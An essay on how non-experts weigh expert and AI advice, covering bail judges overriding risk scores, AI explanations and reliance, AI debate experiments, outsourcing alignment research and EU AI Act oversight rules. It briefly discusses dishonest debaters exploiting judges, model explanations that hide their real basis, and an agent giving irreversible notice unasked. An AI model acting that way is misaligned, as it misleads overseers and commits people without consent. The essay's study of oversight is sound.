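A non-expert who counts the experts on each side also needs to know whether they reached their opinions independently. Suppose a patient thinks he is as likely to need an operation as not, and every surgeon he asks is right 80% of the time. When the first one says yes, the odds that he needs it become four to one. If two more say yes independently, the odds rise to 64 to one. But if those two trained under the first and always repeat what she says, the odds stay at four to one.

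Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose the odds that she is right are four to one, and he would agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement then raises the odds to six to one. So a few experts who think for themselves can outweigh a larger number who copy one another. Goldman wouldn't believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders.

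Levy objects that laypeople can't tell how much experts depend on one another, or how much is too much. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and is right to do so. The proper amount of trust differs between fields, and only people in the field know what it is. When dissenters accuse climate scientists of groupthink, a layperson has to know how climate science works to check whether the accusation is true.

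Credentials help non-experts rule out people who have none, but in long-running disputes both sides usually have impressive ones. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who later allied himself with people spreading doubt about climate change.

It is often easier to find out who is paying an expert. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but knowing who paid for a study is still useful to a patient. Levy replies that climate sceptics accuse scientists of having interests too, since many scientists depend on grants for their salaries. He doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks a layperson who seriously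 wonders whether they are would find it hard to tell.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence non-experts have. A non-expert in 2000 couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she knows something they don't.

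Judging experts by their track records works only when everyone can eventually see what happened. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how many people died because of the 2008 recession. One estimate puts the extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries above 250,000, while other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession. Deaths are about the easiest outcome to count, and if experts can't agree on the record, laypeople can't use it to rank them. A surgeon's record can also mislead, because if she turns away frail patients, fewer of her patients will die even if she is no better at operating.

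### Better systems of trust

Levy compares laypeople who choose between experts to experts who make claims outside their own field. Philosophers call the latter epistemic trespassing and treat it as a reason to discount what the expert says. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses may have no special ability to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if a trained scientist is unreliable in a neighboring field, a person with no scientific training can't be much better at settling a dispute among scientists.

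In Levy's view, people use Goldman's evidence to extend the trust they already have. People who trust the New York Times or Fox News also trust the professors who appear there. They usually haven't checked the professors' records, but they are responding sensibly to the name and university they are given. If one audience ends up with worse beliefs than the other, it is because they started with a worse source, so telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help.

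Levy would rather change the information people find. When people began to trade with strangers in distant towns, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so they came to rely on trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules instead. Levy wants something similar for information, with reliable news sources reaching more people and publicly trusted institutions endorsing well-tested claims. A hospital that published each surgeon's results, adjusted for how ill the surgeon's patients were, might help the patient with the aneurysm more than a leaflet on how to question a surgeon.

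Levy admits that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse such a system. People who distrust whoever runs it will ignore it. But it would at least leave the checking to people who are able to do it, instead of asking every patient to do it.

Levy's argument is strongest for disputes that have gone on for years. He says that if a track record could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it to do so. The disputes that remain are the hardest to judge, and in some of them one side is trying to confuse the public. A patient comparing two surgeons may have an easier choice, but neither Goldman nor Levy measured how often people choose correctly.

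### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists study advice-taking by having a person answer a question, see an adviser's answer, and then answer again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the person moved toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200, and finishes at 130 has moved 30% of the way.

Moving too little makes people less accurate. Suppose a woman estimates house prices with a typical error of £20,000, and her adviser's typical error is £10,000. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Her final error, calculated as a root mean square, depends on how far she moves toward the adviser's figure:

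| How far she moves | Typical error of her final estimate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | £20,000 |
| 30% of the way | £14,300 |
| 50% | £11,200 |
| 60% | £10,000 |
| 80% | £8,900 |
| All the way | £10,000 |

The non-expert does best by moving her estimate 80% of the way to the adviser's, so her own estimate is useful even though the adviser is much better. This supports weighing advice rather than simply copying it, and the benefit is clearer here than on yes-or-no questions, where the less reliable person's opinion seldom changes the answer. But she does better than copying only if she moves more than 60% of the way. If she moves halfway, she does worse than if she had ignored her own estimate.

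Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* and report that people who feel more competent are less willing to follow advice. Experts tend to underuse advice even when it is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow bad advice without examining it enough. In research by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

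According to the same review, Jussupow and colleagues found that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice from an AI system, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while less experienced ones were more easily misled when the system was wrong. The two groups seem to differ in how willing they are to accept advice in general, which suggests that neither is good at telling sound advice from unsound.

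### Formulas and the broken leg

In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) describe a large body of work since the 1950s in which simple statistical models often outperformed the experts who had trained them. They attribute much of this to consistency. A doctor may judge the same case differently when she is tired, ill or in a bad mood, while a model gives the same answer every time.

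A formula can also leave out an obvious fact. In a well-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he nearly always does, but his friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula. However, anyone who overrides a formula can claim to know of a similar exception, and defenders of formulas suspect that people make exceptions far too often.

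According to Chignell and colleagues, an expert will do better than the formula if she departs from it mostly because she knows something true about unusual cases, and worse if she departs from it mostly because she is inconsistent. Somebody has to count the departures to find out which reason is more common.

### Judges who override a risk score

The best available count comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges chose whether to release defendants who were awaiting trial. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. The report recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest and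 releasing everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

The judges could override the recommendations for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release the defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain him, or 18% of all recommendations.

Judges are trained professionals, but most of them were the non-experts here because they predicted missed court dates and rearrests less reliably than the score did.

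A judge might override the score because she thinks the city locks up too many people, not because she thinks the score has misjudged anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 that the score ranked as safest. If more of hers failed to appear in court or were arrested, she was worse than the score at identifying risky defendants.

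The judge may have detained some of the 80 defendants the score picked, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this problem by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in shifts, so which defendant came before which judge was largely a matter of chance. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and what those defendants did is a good guide to what similar defendants would have done if stricter judges had released them.

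On average, the judges' overrides increased the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score. When they overrode the score, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% could have got better results by tossing a coin. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

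The law in this city allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, not other aims such as keeping families together. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings or only new violent offences, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. One weakness of the measure is that an arrest isn't proof of a crime, but this affects the judges and the score alike.

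Other professionals have done badly too. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. They may know when the guidelines don't apply, or they could be overconfident.

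### The judges who did better than the score

The remaining 10% of the bail judges beat the score when they overrode it. They had similar politics to the other judges and about as many years on the bench, and they overrode the score about as often, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

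The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that wasn't part of the score. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the score used. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, so whatever else they considered was mostly noise.

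In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain others whose own risk was low.

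Little of this insight can have come from observing the defendants, because the judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Every judge could read in the report about such things as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but the better judges were better at recognizing which of these mattered.

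Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to decide which judges should be allowed to override the score and which should follow it. The average judge released about 500 people, and about 16% of people on release got into trouble. By a rough calculation, luck alone will often shift a judge's rate by 1.6 points in either direction, which is most of the 2.4-point gap between the average judge and the score. So the researchers can say that roughly six of the 62 judges beat the score, but they can't say with confidence which six, and a judge who believes she is one of them has even less evidence than they do.

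A judge who follows a risk score may not have been convinced by it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, which gives the judge a reason to follow it whether or not it is right.

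### AI systems that sometimes decline to advise

AI systems now give advice in many settings where people once used simple formulas, but the advice doesn't always help. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people with an AI adviser did worse than they could have done alone. That number doesn't show how common the problem is, since it leaves out the papers in which advice helped, but it does show that people can't be relied on to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

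One response is to build systems that withhold advice that is unlikely to be useful. Non-experts then have fewer errors to catch, but they may lose confidence in a system that sometimes gives no advice.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2026. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 455, after excluding those who failed checks on their attention or understanding of the instructions. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. Every question had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI system's advice, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether an answer was right.

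For one group, the system gave advice on all eight questions. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six, which the researchers picked at random, although they had told participants that it would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial. Everyone received advice on the last two questions, and it always pointed to a good option. The researchers measured how often people switched to it:

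| | System always advised | System sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The confident participants took good advice more often if the system had sometimes stayed silent. The other participants took it slightly less often, though that drop is small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions is unlikely to be due to chance.

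Confident people seem to have stayed interested in the advice when the system sometimes declined to give it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later in the group that got it every time, but rose from 61% to 67% in the other group. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement get tired of comparing it with someone else's. Confident participants did report less mental effort when the system sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

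People's reactions depended on how skilled they thought they were. Their actual accuracy at the start made no detectable difference. In an exploratory analysis, the confident participants also gave more correct final answers when the system had sometimes declined, as expected given that they accepted more good advice.

However, the system never gave bad advice in this experiment, so Wolczynski and colleagues measured how willing people were to follow a reliable adviser but could not test whether they would notice an unreliable one. Making confident people more receptive could do harm if the adviser were often wrong. As people came to trust the system's answers more, the system would also need to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

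### When going against the expert helps

Overriding an expert helps most clearly when the non-expert knows something relevant that the expert has left out, as the farmer did about the wind off the lake. The better bail judges had such information, but most of the other judges presumably thought they had it too.

People should also make few exceptions, at least if they don't know how good their exceptions are. If nine judges in ten do harm when they override the score, a judge picked at random will do less harm by overriding it less often. Likewise, the hiring managers who overrode most did worst. But the best bail judges made as many exceptions as their colleagues and did better because they chose them better. With a strict limit on overrides, they would have lost some of their advantage.

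Feedback should help people choose better, but the evidence here is indirect. Angelova and colleagues compare the best judges to the top performers in forecasting tournaments, who are unusually good at separating useful information from noise. They cite Satopää and colleagues, who found that measures to improve forecasts worked mainly by reducing noise. Tournament forecasters eventually find out what happened, whereas a bail judge finds out only about the people she releases. If she detains a man whose score favored release, she never learns whether he would have come back to court, so she can keep making the same mistake for years.

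A patient is in a worse position than the judge, whose hundreds of decisions can be added up and compared with the score. The patient will probably decide about an aneurysm only once, and even a good recovery won't tell him whether he was right to go against his surgeon's advice.

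## Whether explanations help people judge advice

A patient who can't learn from experience can still ask his surgeon to explain her reasons. Lackey wants experts to explain theirs so that people can weigh their advice, and courts now require doctors to give some explanation. Similarly, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may need explanations from an AI system before they can oversee it effectively.

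All of this assumes that hearing the reasons helps a non-expert tell good advice from bad, but it might only make him accept advice more often. Suppose a woman gets advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of the answers are right. She accepts three quarters of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, so she is correct on 65 questions. If explanations then lead her to accept every answer, she will be correct on 80, though she still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If only 20 of the answers had been right, the same change would have cut her score from 35 to 20.

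So an experiment on explanations has to count how often people accept right advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice.

### Advisers no better than the people they advise

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. People would have done best by copying the system, and anything that made them agree with it more would have raised their score.

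Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on a review's most important words or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

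On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. People who saw the system's answers and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw explanations scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains on its right answers and the losses on its wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

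Book reviews were a partial exception, because people caught more of the system's mistakes on them when it gave explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants stopped taking the explanations seriously after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

They also tried having the system argue for both possible answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its unsure answers less often, but their scores didn't significantly improve. Doubting an answer helped only if people could then work out the right one themselves.

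### Explanations from language models

Highlighting a few words is a crude way to explain advice, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent explanations without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right for about 75% of the cars. In both experiments, only some of the advice came with an explanation.

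| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, no explanation | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions, with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Used cars, with explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

People accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. With the cars, the rise in accepting wrong advice is small enough to be due to chance, and explanations improved people's overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. But Mishra and colleagues found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the group that saw the most information was right only 66.9% of the time. Its members would have scored 75% by copying the model, so their overriding did harm, as it did with most of the bail judges.

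Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two separate assessments by the model, one based only on a car's photographs and the other only on its specifications. When the two assessments conflicted, seeing them didn't change people's decisions. When they agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the model was no more accurate on those cars. Overall, people who saw the two assessments rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for people who didn't. They still made slightly more correct decisions, because most of the advice was right. If the model had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the extra detail would have made them less accurate.

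Calling these people gullible would be a little unfair. Agreement between two assessments is usually a good sign, and it was uninformative here only because the researchers had selected the cars to make it so.

Links to sources did help people catch Theta's mistakes, and so did contradictions in its explanations. When Kim and colleagues added links but no explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers (68.2%) and more right ones (73.4%). People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In the Brazil question, for example, some participants noticed that Theta's own population figures gave a share closer to half than to two thirds.

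So an explanation can expose a mistake if readers can recognize the mistake in it. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% said they would probably ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 28% if it gave one. The links in this experiment were also genuine and mostly relevant, unlike the citations the Quebec arbitrator got from his AI tool.

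*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanations can improve people's judgment. Participants answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT, which was right on six. People who saw only its answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones, and found the correct answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The average score rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above ChatGPT's own 60%.

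Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for two different results, which looks like a mistake. Someone should repeat the experiment before anybody relies on it. Still, the result is plausible, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to judge an answer, and she can check each step of the explanation against it. That can't fully explain the result, since Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no such benefit. Cohen and colleagues also tested the expert-written explanations from that older experiment, and these helped much less than ChatGPT's.

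In one experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing part of a pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Debate before a less informed judge

When only one expert explains, the non-expert hears only what that expert chooses to say. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person or a weaker AI system, who then decides which is right. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might still recognize it once the other debater pointed it out. Goldman hoped that watching two experts answer each other would help laypeople in a similar way.

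In the best-known early experiments, including those of Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can help here by bringing out evidence from the passage. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over listening to a single adviser. When the debaters had no hidden passage, judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves. This is discouraging because an expert usually has more skill than a non-expert as well as more information, and she can't convey her skill by quoting a passage.

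Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden passage. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong language model, and the judges were people with no expertise in the subject. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. In the main one, each person judged a single debate on a little-known scientific or technological development:

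1. The judge read two statements and chose the one she believed. For example, one statement might say that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that it was limited to exploratory research.
2. She rated her confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.
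3. She read a debate in which each copy of Claude defended one statement. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and they wrote at the same time so that neither could reply to the other within a round.
4. She chose between the statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison group, a single copy of Claude argued for one statement, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

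Random guessing would have been right half the time, so debate took judges from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. That is still too inaccurate to rely on when choosing an operation. The debate group also started about ten points below the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. On a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this too could have been chance.

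The comparison may also be unfair to single advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that such experiments can make an adviser artificially weak by forcing it to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen, whereas a surgeon, for example, normally chooses which operation to recommend. Still, other researchers found a similar pattern with claims about Covid-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

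Debate worked better when several people judged it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

Results were mixed when weaker AI models did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. So a company that saves money by having a weaker model judge debates can't assume that debate will help the model as it helps people.

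### Persuasive advisers and reasons invented afterwards

Someone who is good at explaining a right answer is often good at making a wrong one sound right too. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that the stronger a single AI adviser was, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate the judges became. The adviser in this kind of experiment argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time, however much he knew beforehand.

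Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Skill at arguing seems to do less damage when somebody equally skilled is arguing back. A patient who doubts his surgeon's advice therefore has a reason to ask another surgeon to criticize it instead of asking the first one to explain it further. Debate still isn't safe, because if judges keep making the same kind of mistake, a dishonest debater can learn to exploit it.

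Another problem is that the reasons an adviser gives may have nothing to do with how she reached her advice. Kim and colleagues note that a language model's explanation usually gives evidence for the answer and doesn't necessarily describe the process that produced it. People do this too, as when an experienced nurse teaches rules she no longer uses.

An explanation that doesn't describe how an adviser reached a conclusion can still help people check that conclusion, but it can mislead them about when to trust the adviser. A valid mathematical proof shows that a theorem is true even if its author first guessed it. But suppose a program calls an X-ray suspicious because of a mark left by one hospital's scanner, then explains its answer by describing a shadow on the left lung. A radiologist can check whether the shadow is there, but she won't learn about the mark, so she won't know that the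 program may fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051 takes some time. Once somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer in a minute. If all expert advice were this easy to check, non-experts would have little to fear from persuasive experts.

Researchers have argued about how much advice is like this because some hope to hand over AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, to AI systems themselves. johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle to this is the client's ignorance. He compares such clients to one in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. She doesn't understand why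 this is impossible, so a less honest expert could give her something that looked right and hide the problems. She couldn't learn by trial and error either, because she wouldn't know anything had gone wrong.

Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this argument "proves way too much", since most office work is done for people who couldn't do it themselves. Tim Cook, for example, couldn't have designed an iPhone alone. Paulson thinks outsourcing works because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

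In response, johnswentworth said that when outsourcing succeeds, there is usually another reason. The client may have been able to do the work himself, may care only about appearances, or may be buying something standardized, such as a simple will. Standardized work tends to be good because other experts can tell when someone is doing it badly, even if clients can't. For example, other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work, even though placebos easily fool patients.

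He also described his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for an app to keep track of his customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can notice such problems without knowing how to program. But the uncle couldn't tell which programmers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until he found a good one. Noticing a failure helps only people who can try again, and a patient may not get a second chance if treatment of the aorta fails.

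The commenter DirectedEvolution offered better examples for Paulson's side. Landing astronauts on the moon was hard, but it was easy to see that they had come back, so President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing any rocket science. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine that way, because in his day there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. A modern trial lets people who could never have invented a vaccine see whether it protects anyone. So experts can make something easier to check by inventing better tests.

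In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy defended the principle that it is easier to understand a good idea than to invent one. If that were mostly false, she argued, someone with a correct solution would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong one. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about the long run, but people may need to judge advice much sooner. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes how confused people were in 2021 about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about the speed of AI progress. Both made reasonable points, and listeners couldn't tell whose were correct.

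Paulson is right about advice that people can test before it does much harm, and about reasoning they can follow one step at a time. The speaker in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a similar distinction, and is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. A customer can judge a roofer's work when it rains, and a reader with enough patience can check an LSAT answer. A pupil can try a coach's advice and see whether he improves.

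The more pessimistic view is right about one-off advice whose results come too late to correct it, especially if the experts disagree. In those cases, an explanation can easily make a non-expert feel that he has checked the advice when he hasn't. If the advice is standard, he can at least have another expert check the reasons. He may also notice that the explanation leaves out something he knows, such as his recent heart attack.

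## Who should be able to override an advanced AI system

A patient who doubts his surgeon can refuse the operation, but he can't stop her from practising or correct her judgement before she sees her next patient. People can often do both with an AI system. Human oversight means their ability to monitor such a system, correct it, disregard its output and stop it. Keeping as much of this power as possible could lead to worse decisions, even though it may sound like ordinary caution. Nine in ten bail judges did worse than a simple risk score when they overrode it, and an advanced AI system may be right far more often than that score.

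### An AI system in each of the five roles

Who needs to be able to override a system depends partly on what it is doing. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement from her former employer. The chatbot is acting as a counsellor, so it should ask how badly she needs the money, lay out her options and state its assumptions. She can then go against its advice without anyone's permission.

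A tutoring program acts as a coach, so it should sometimes give a pupil a hint when he asks for the answer. If his mother uses the same program that evening to check an electricity bill, she wants the answer, but nothing on the screen shows that the program's role has changed. A student who types "help me with my essay" might want coaching or might want the work done for her. Her request doesn't show which, but the program can quickly ask her.

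An AI system that delivers finished work, such as a tax return or a piece of software, is like a tradesperson. The customer needs a specification, a way to test the result and somebody who will pay if it turns out badly. An AI system has no money or licence to lose, so the company that sells it or the accountant who uses it has to guarantee the work. Whoever gives that guarantee needs the power to reject the work.

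A system that decides who gets a loan is more like a judge than an arbitrator, since applicants usually have no say in whether the bank uses it. A rejected applicant needs reasons that somebody else can review. But a language model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, so a reviewer who reads only those reasons could approve a decision made for other reasons. The reviewer should therefore start from the applicant's file. A system is more like an arbitrator if two sides in a dispute agree to let it decide. They can also agree to do without reasons, if they accept that they may never find out about a mistake.

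The woman with the settlement can override her counsellor herself, but a bank can't let disappointed applicants reverse its decisions, because nearly all of them would. Applicants therefore depend on someone at the bank having the power to override the system and using that power well.

### Agents that act before anyone can refuse

People can refuse an action only if someone asks them first. A surgeon has to get her patient's consent before operating, but AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may act before anyone can refuse.

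Suppose a man tells an AI agent to arrange his father's move into a care home. It compares homes, writes to three of them, pays a deposit and gives notice on his father's flat. The man would have refused the last step, but by the time he hears about it, the landlord has found a new tenant. He and the agent never disagreed, because he had no chance to object before it gave notice.

A person overseeing an AI system could insist on approving every step. If a task has 400 steps and each takes 20 seconds to review, that takes more than two hours, and long before the end the person will probably be clicking "yes" without reading. The person could also approve the whole task at the start, but that leaves the details to the system, much as a patient might leave them to a surgeon.

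It would be more sensible for the agent to ask before taking any step that can't be reversed, costs more than a set amount or commits another person. This protects the son only if the agent recognises such steps, and it may classify a letter to a landlord as routine. He would be safer if he also limited what the agent could do, for example by denying it access to his father's email account, so that it couldn't give notice from there even if it misclassified the letter.

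Gaube and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems in which many agents interact. They accept that real-time oversight of these systems may not be feasible, and suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that people set before using them.

Even if the agent asks the son about everything, it leaves out his father, who will have to live in the care home. The landlord and the three homes also deal with an agent they didn't choose. A right to refuse protects only the people who are asked, so the son should decide the big questions with his father before he delegates the rest to the agent.

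### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must supply these systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour.
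2. Stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, which the Act calls automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The fourth and fifth powers differ in how many people they affect. A radiologist who rejects a program's reading of one scan changes one patient's diagnosis. If she stops the program, everyone waiting for a reading has to wait for a doctor instead.

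The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The examples in the first row come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the National Law Review, which also gives the example of medical devices.

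| High-risk systems | Examples | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | Hiring, education, migration, credit assessment, law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems within products that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | A hiring program that a firm bought in 2026 | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
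| Systems meant for public authorities | A program that a government office uses to assess claims | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

So a private firm that bought a hiring program in 2026 could keep using it for years without Article 14 ever applying, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

Article 14 gives these powers to overseers and not to the people being evaluated, so a rejected job applicant gets no veto. It also has no rule for when overseers should override, and its only warning to them is about trusting a system too much. The bail judges mostly trusted themselves too much, and a law written with them in mind would have included a warning about that as well.

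The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate checks catch more mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm only 9% of them, but if the second always signs what the first has signed, the figure stays at 30%.

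### What overseers need besides the power

A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once a person reviews the system's decisions. Overseers don't always judge well, partly because they can't always tell how a system reached its result.

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for oversight to work, three for monitoring and two for intervening. To illustrate them, suppose a recruiter has to check 300 rejections by a hiring program every working day, which gives her about a minute and a half for each.

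1. The right information has to be available. If she sees only the program's score and not the application, she has nothing to check it against.
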